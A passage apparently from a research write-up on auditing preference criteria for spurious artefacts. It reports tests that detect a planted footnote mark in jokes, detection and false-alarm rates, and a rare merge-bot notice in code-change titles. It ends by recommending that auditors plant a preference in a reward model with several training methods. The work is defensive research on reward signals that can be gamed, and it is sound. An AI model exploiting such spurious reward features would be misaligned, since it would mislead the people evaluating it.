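| Variation explained by length, format and the mark | 89%, 100% | 5%, 3% | Above 50% |
| Correlation with a classifier that reads short character sequences | 0.60, 0.62 | 0.22, 0.13 | Above 0.5 |
| Fall in AUC when comparing only jokes that match on the mark | 0.20, 0.21 | None | Above 0.08 |
| AUC after scrambling the word order | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.49 | More than 0.10 from 0.5 |

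The scrambling test didn't detect the mark because scrambling moved the mark away from the end of the joke. The other three tests flagged both planted criteria, but two of them used the mark's location. An auditor looking for an unknown artefact wouldn't know the location, so the character classifier's result is the most impressive of the three.

The statistical tests flagged none of the 112 criteria that Spangher and colleagues had classed as measures of quality. If these criteria are typical, the false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. But the tests flagged only 6 of the 68 criteria classed as spurious, missing 91% of them. A test that never flagged anything would also have raised no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate has to be read alongside the detection rate. A flag therefore deserves attention, but its absence is only weak evidence that a criterion measures quality.

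The audit therefore depends on the language model's judgement to catch the other 62. Its success on these is hard to assess, because deciding which criteria count as spurious requires the same kind of judgement. The planted criteria are better evidence, since the researchers knew the truth about them. A fresh language model correctly classified both planted criteria and the other seven in the test. It also correctly classified all 156 planted pairs over 39 rounds of searching for criteria, although in two rounds of a further search both auditing models missed a planted item.

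Rare artefacts were harder to find. Of 141,644 titles of proposed code changes, 85 contained a notice from an automated merging system. The notice wasn't among the character classifier's most informative sequences, but a test of that specific phrase revealed the problem. Only 19% of the changes with the notice were recorded as accepted, compared with 86% of the others.

Weak artefacts could also go unflagged. If the footnote mark had been on 35% of popular jokes and 25% of unpopular ones, its AUC would have been 0.55. Comparing only jokes that matched on the mark would have lowered this by 0.05, which is less than the 0.08 needed for a flag.

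An auditor can also plant a preference by training it into a reward model, but the test result may then depend on the training method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the choice of method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour, so the auditor should plant the same preference with several training methods.
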